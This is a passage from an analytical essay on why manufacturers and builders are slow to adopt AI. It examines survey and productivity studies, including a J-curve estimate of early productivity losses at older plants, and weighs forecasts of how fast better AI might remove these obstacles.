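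Better records would help a job shop much less. Job shops make small batches or single items to order, and McElheran and colleagues point out that a system such as machine vision typically gets too few repeated cases there to learn from. Even if the shop recorded everything perfectly, it could still have little data that would help a model with the next order. Many builders have the same problem, so digitisation wouldn't fix their shortage of data either.

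Kunecová, Prester and colleagues, in *Why do manufacturing firms struggle with artificial intelligence?*, analysed the barriers reported by 472 manufacturers in Spain, Slovenia, Slovakia and Croatia. Using factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, they found that lack of usefulness or fit formed its own group, separate from lack of resources and from problems in the business environment. This suggests that firms reporting no clear use for AI don't just mean that they can't afford it. A better test would be whether plants with poor records are more likely to report no use for AI than other plants in the same industry, but McElheran and colleagues don't report that comparison.

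Companies seem to complain about data more once they have started using AI. In a 2026 survey by the market research firm IoT Analytics, 96 percent of machine builders used AI internally, and their main barriers were high cost and data infrastructure. Many of these deployments remain limited to selected uses or sites, according to one of the firm's analysts quoted in the trade publication ChannelLife. The RICS survey of property and construction showed a similar pattern. Missing data may therefore be less of an obstacle to trying AI than to expanding it beyond a few projects.

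### Why AI can lower productivity at first

McElheran and colleagues also studied what happened to the plants that did use AI. They expected a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls after a company adopts a technology and later rises.

Their example is a production line whose settings an AI system adjusts by trial and error. The old settings were decent but not the best possible. To find better ones, the system has to try some that turn out worse, and the factory loses output each time. The system can also add costs elsewhere in the factory. If it speeds up one station, the next may not keep up, so half-finished goods accumulate. Managers who don't yet trust the system may keep the old line running as a backup.

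The researchers combined each plant's answers about AI into an index and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely plants vary. In a simple comparison, plants with more AI produced more, but they were also larger and differed in many other ways. When the researchers accounted for size, industry, management, age, equipment and other software, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.33 percent less productive, meaning it got less value from the same workers and equipment.

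This is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way. The same data contain weak evidence that plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 were more likely to use AI in 2021. If struggling plants turned to AI for help, AI users would look less productive even if AI did them no harm.

### Where the 44 percent comes from

To get closer to the causal effect of AI on productivity, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes some plants more likely to use AI but has no other connection with their productivity. Their instrument was whether the manager had left "lack of AI expertise" off the list of barriers. They reasoned that a plant might happen to have people who understand AI without being better or worse run than its neighbours.

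Plants that reported no skills gap scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index than similar plants that reported one, and produced about 6 percent less per worker. If the extra AI was the only reason for the lower output, an increase of a full standard deviation, about twelve times as much, would lower labour productivity by about 54 percent. When the researchers also allowed for each plant's equipment, the estimated loss was 44 percent, with a wide margin of error from about 13 to 65 percent.

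Multiplying by twelve makes the estimate fragile. About 88 percent of managers didn't report a skills gap, and many of them had probably never looked into AI closely enough to find one. Perhaps better-run plants were more likely to investigate AI and discover that they lacked the skills. Plants with no reported gap would then be slightly less productive for reasons unrelated to AI, and the calculation would multiply that difference by twelve as well.

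The researchers checked for this kind of problem in job shops and single-plant companies. In both groups, plants without a skills gap used no more AI than plants with one, so they shouldn't have been less productive. The differences in productivity were small, but the margins of error are wide enough to include the 6 percent gap found across all plants, so the check is only mildly reassuring.

The 44 percent figure, if right, applies only to plants that used more AI only because they had no skills gap, about 3 percent of the sample, rather than to the average factory. It excludes companies that expected enough from AI that they would have hired the experts they needed. The plants in that 3 percent were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but 60 percent less likely to be highly digitised.

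McElheran and colleagues think that being less digitised probably left these plants with less or poorer training data, which worsened their early results. If so, missing data didn't stop these plants from adopting AI but made adoption more expensive. A manager who saw this happen at another plant might well report cost as the main obstacle in the next survey.

### What older plants gave up

Plants more than 25 years old suffered most of the losses. The study links this to structured management practices, such as setting clear production targets and regularly reviewing performance. In old plants, more AI use went with a sharp decline in these practices, particularly in reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and making sure everyone knew the targets.

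At an American car plant studied in earlier research, workers noted problems on whiteboards beside the line, and managers used the notes to change the process. Everyone who did the same job then benefited from what one person had noticed. This took hardly any technology, yet it did much of what the interviews and AI assistants described earlier are meant to do. A plant that replaces such practices with an AI dashboard may lose its best way of learning what its workers know.

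The study combines two estimates to attribute about half of the older plants' losses to lower management scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered an old plant's management score by 0.83 standard deviations. A field experiment in Indian manufacturing found that better management raised productivity substantially. Applying that result to the lower score gives a loss of 32 percent, about half of the total estimated loss of 68 percent at old plants.

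But percentage losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32 percent of its productivity must lose 53 percent of the remainder to be down 68 percent overall. By that calculation, the dropped practices account for about a third of the loss. Both estimates rely on the same instrument as the 44 percent figure, so their sizes are doubtful. It is more believable that old plants have more to lose, since their routines took years to develop. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly in established firms.

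Older companies are also less likely to use AI at all, according to the summary in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* of the four-country executive survey. That could be because they are slow to change or see how much disruption a change would cause.

### Did the early users recover?

For the later part of the curve, the researchers used a different dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. They compared each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012, when they assume hardly any firms used AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2 percent in productivity.

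Over the next four years, the firms with more AI grew faster. For each additional standard deviation of AI, employment grew by an extra 0.8 percentage points, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. Revenue grew by an extra 0.5 points and revenue per worker by 0.3 points.

These gains fit the J-curve, but 0.3 points is far too little to offset a 2 percent loss. The figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021, which excludes any that failed partly because of an expensive AI project. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell when the gains begin to exceed the losses. They estimate that a standard deviation more AI added roughly 1.1 points to the productivity growth of a five-year-old firm, compared with about 0.3 points for a 25-year-old one.

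All of this happened before ChatGPT. The AI in these factories mostly inspected parts, forecast sales or predicted breakdowns. Drafting emails with a chatbot doesn't require rearranging a production line, so it shouldn't cause a comparable dip. Coding agents have also made it much cheaper to connect a factory's systems, so cost and expertise are probably smaller barriers than they were in 2021. But a model that schedules production or changes machine settings could still disrupt an old plant's routines.

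### Organisation and products in German factories

In *Exploring AI adoption in manufacturing*, Heimberger, Horvat and colleagues set out to compare technical and organisational obstacles directly. They used a 2021–22 survey of German manufacturers with at least 20 employees, 14 percent of which used AI in production. The technical score covered production software, IT staff and data security. The organisational score covered digital skills, training, worker involvement in innovation, and research partnerships.

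Forty percent of the firms scored high on technical readiness and 28 percent on organisational readiness. Firms that scored high on organisational readiness had 2.1 times the odds of using AI compared with firms that scored low, and the corresponding figure for technical readiness was 2.0. The organisational result narrowly reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and the technical result narrowly missed it, which is a poor reason to accept the researchers' conclusion that organisation has the greater influence.

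Firms that scored high on both kinds of readiness had three times the odds of using AI as firms with low combined readiness. If 10 percent of the low group used AI, for example, 25 percent of the high group would. The two kinds of readiness seem to work together, though most firms with high scores still used no AI in production.

The scores are also a weak test of whether missing data holds factories back. A firm with planning software, electronic orders and a product design system could get full marks for data without any sensors on its machines. The organisational score includes points for showing work instructions on screens, which is a form of digitisation.

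The results by product type are harder to reconcile with the claim about unwritten expertise. Among makers of complex products, 20 percent used AI in production, compared with 8 percent of those making simple ones. Heimberger and colleagues had expected the opposite, because simple products made in large volumes are easier to automate. Complex products presumably take more judgement to make, so if unwritten expertise were the main obstacle, their makers should use AI less. Perhaps these makers have more to gain from AI, since a complex product can go wrong in more ways and a defect costs more. Batch size made no clear difference, which also fits poorly with the argument that job shops see too few repeated cases.

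After the researchers controlled for industry, product and readiness, AI use was lowest among firms with somewhat more than 100 employees and higher among both smaller and larger ones. Large firms can spread the cost over more production, and small ones may find it easier to change direction. The sample had no firms with fewer than 20 employees, so it doesn't cover the typical small builder. However, the American figures by firm size suggest that size alone doesn't explain why construction lags.

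### Liability, regulation and thin margins

Only 1 percent of American plant managers mentioned regulation, but the question covered only uncertainty over rules and standards, not clear prohibitions or liability for an AI system's mistakes. Prohibitions and liability matter more to a bridge inspector who has to sign a report, or to an engineer who becomes responsible for a changed drawing, than to a factory that uses AI to forecast sales. The German and American surveys covered only manufacturers, so neither shows how much liability slows construction or field services.

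Heavy machinery is a closer comparison, because the machines can kill people and manufacturers often customise them for each buyer. In *Enablers and barriers to AI adoption*, Valtonen, Kokkonen and colleagues (2026) studied several of these manufacturers. They looked at conditions outside the company, within the organisation and among individual employees, and found that the maturity of the technology was not the main influence on adoption. Case studies like these can show how an obstacle works, but not how much it delays an industry.

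Thin margins make every other obstacle worse. Suppose a company's output falls by 1.33 percent while it learns to use AI, and its costs stay the same. If it normally keeps 15 percent of its revenue as profit, its profit falls by about 9 percent, compared with about 27 percent if it keeps only 5 percent. A contractor with thin margins therefore has good reason to let other companies make the early mistakes, even if it expects AI to pay off eventually.

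### Will better AI remove these obstacles?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect advanced AI to transform society, but argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

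The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he revised his forecast.

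If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a much better model in 2028 would change an old factory only as fast as its managers could retrain people, rearrange production and learn which decisions to leave to the system. Gaps in the data would also close slowly, because someone must pay for the sensors and mechanics must get used to recording what they find.

Some evidence suggests that organisation can be a bottleneck even where AI works extremely well. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives, including some at a large manufacturer in the American Midwest, keep describing small teams that have become ten to a hundred times more productive. The result has been infighting and confusion about how to coordinate the work, rather than a boom across the company. These are executives' stories rather than measurements, and they don't appear to be about the shop floor.

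If Patel is right, AI could remove several of the barriers that plant managers named. A factory without AI experts could have the AI itself look for worthwhile uses, write the software to connect the systems and work out which sensors to buy. The AI might even be good at reorganising factories, and could advise an old plant to keep its whiteboards. In field services, an apprentice with a phone could get advice as good as the best mechanic's, so AI use could rise quickly even while people still did every repair.

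An expert AI would still need someone to put a microphone near the pump, and a person or a capable robot to replace the bearing. Progress in mathematics is also an imperfect guide to physical work, because a computer can check a formal proof without a physical trial, whereas testing a new way of sealing a basement may take several winters. Patel's forecast about AI researchers may matter more here than the one about experts in every field, because better AI research could speed up the development of robots.

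The two views differ most on what would happen to existing companies. Young firms gained more from AI in the study by McElheran and colleagues, and expert AI could help newcomers run a business well from the start. New firms could then change an industry by taking work from old ones before the old ones reorganised. That would be very slow in steelmaking, where a newcomer has to finance and build a mill. A new building contractor can rent equipment and start much sooner, but it would still need crews, insurance and a client willing to hire a firm with no finished buildings.
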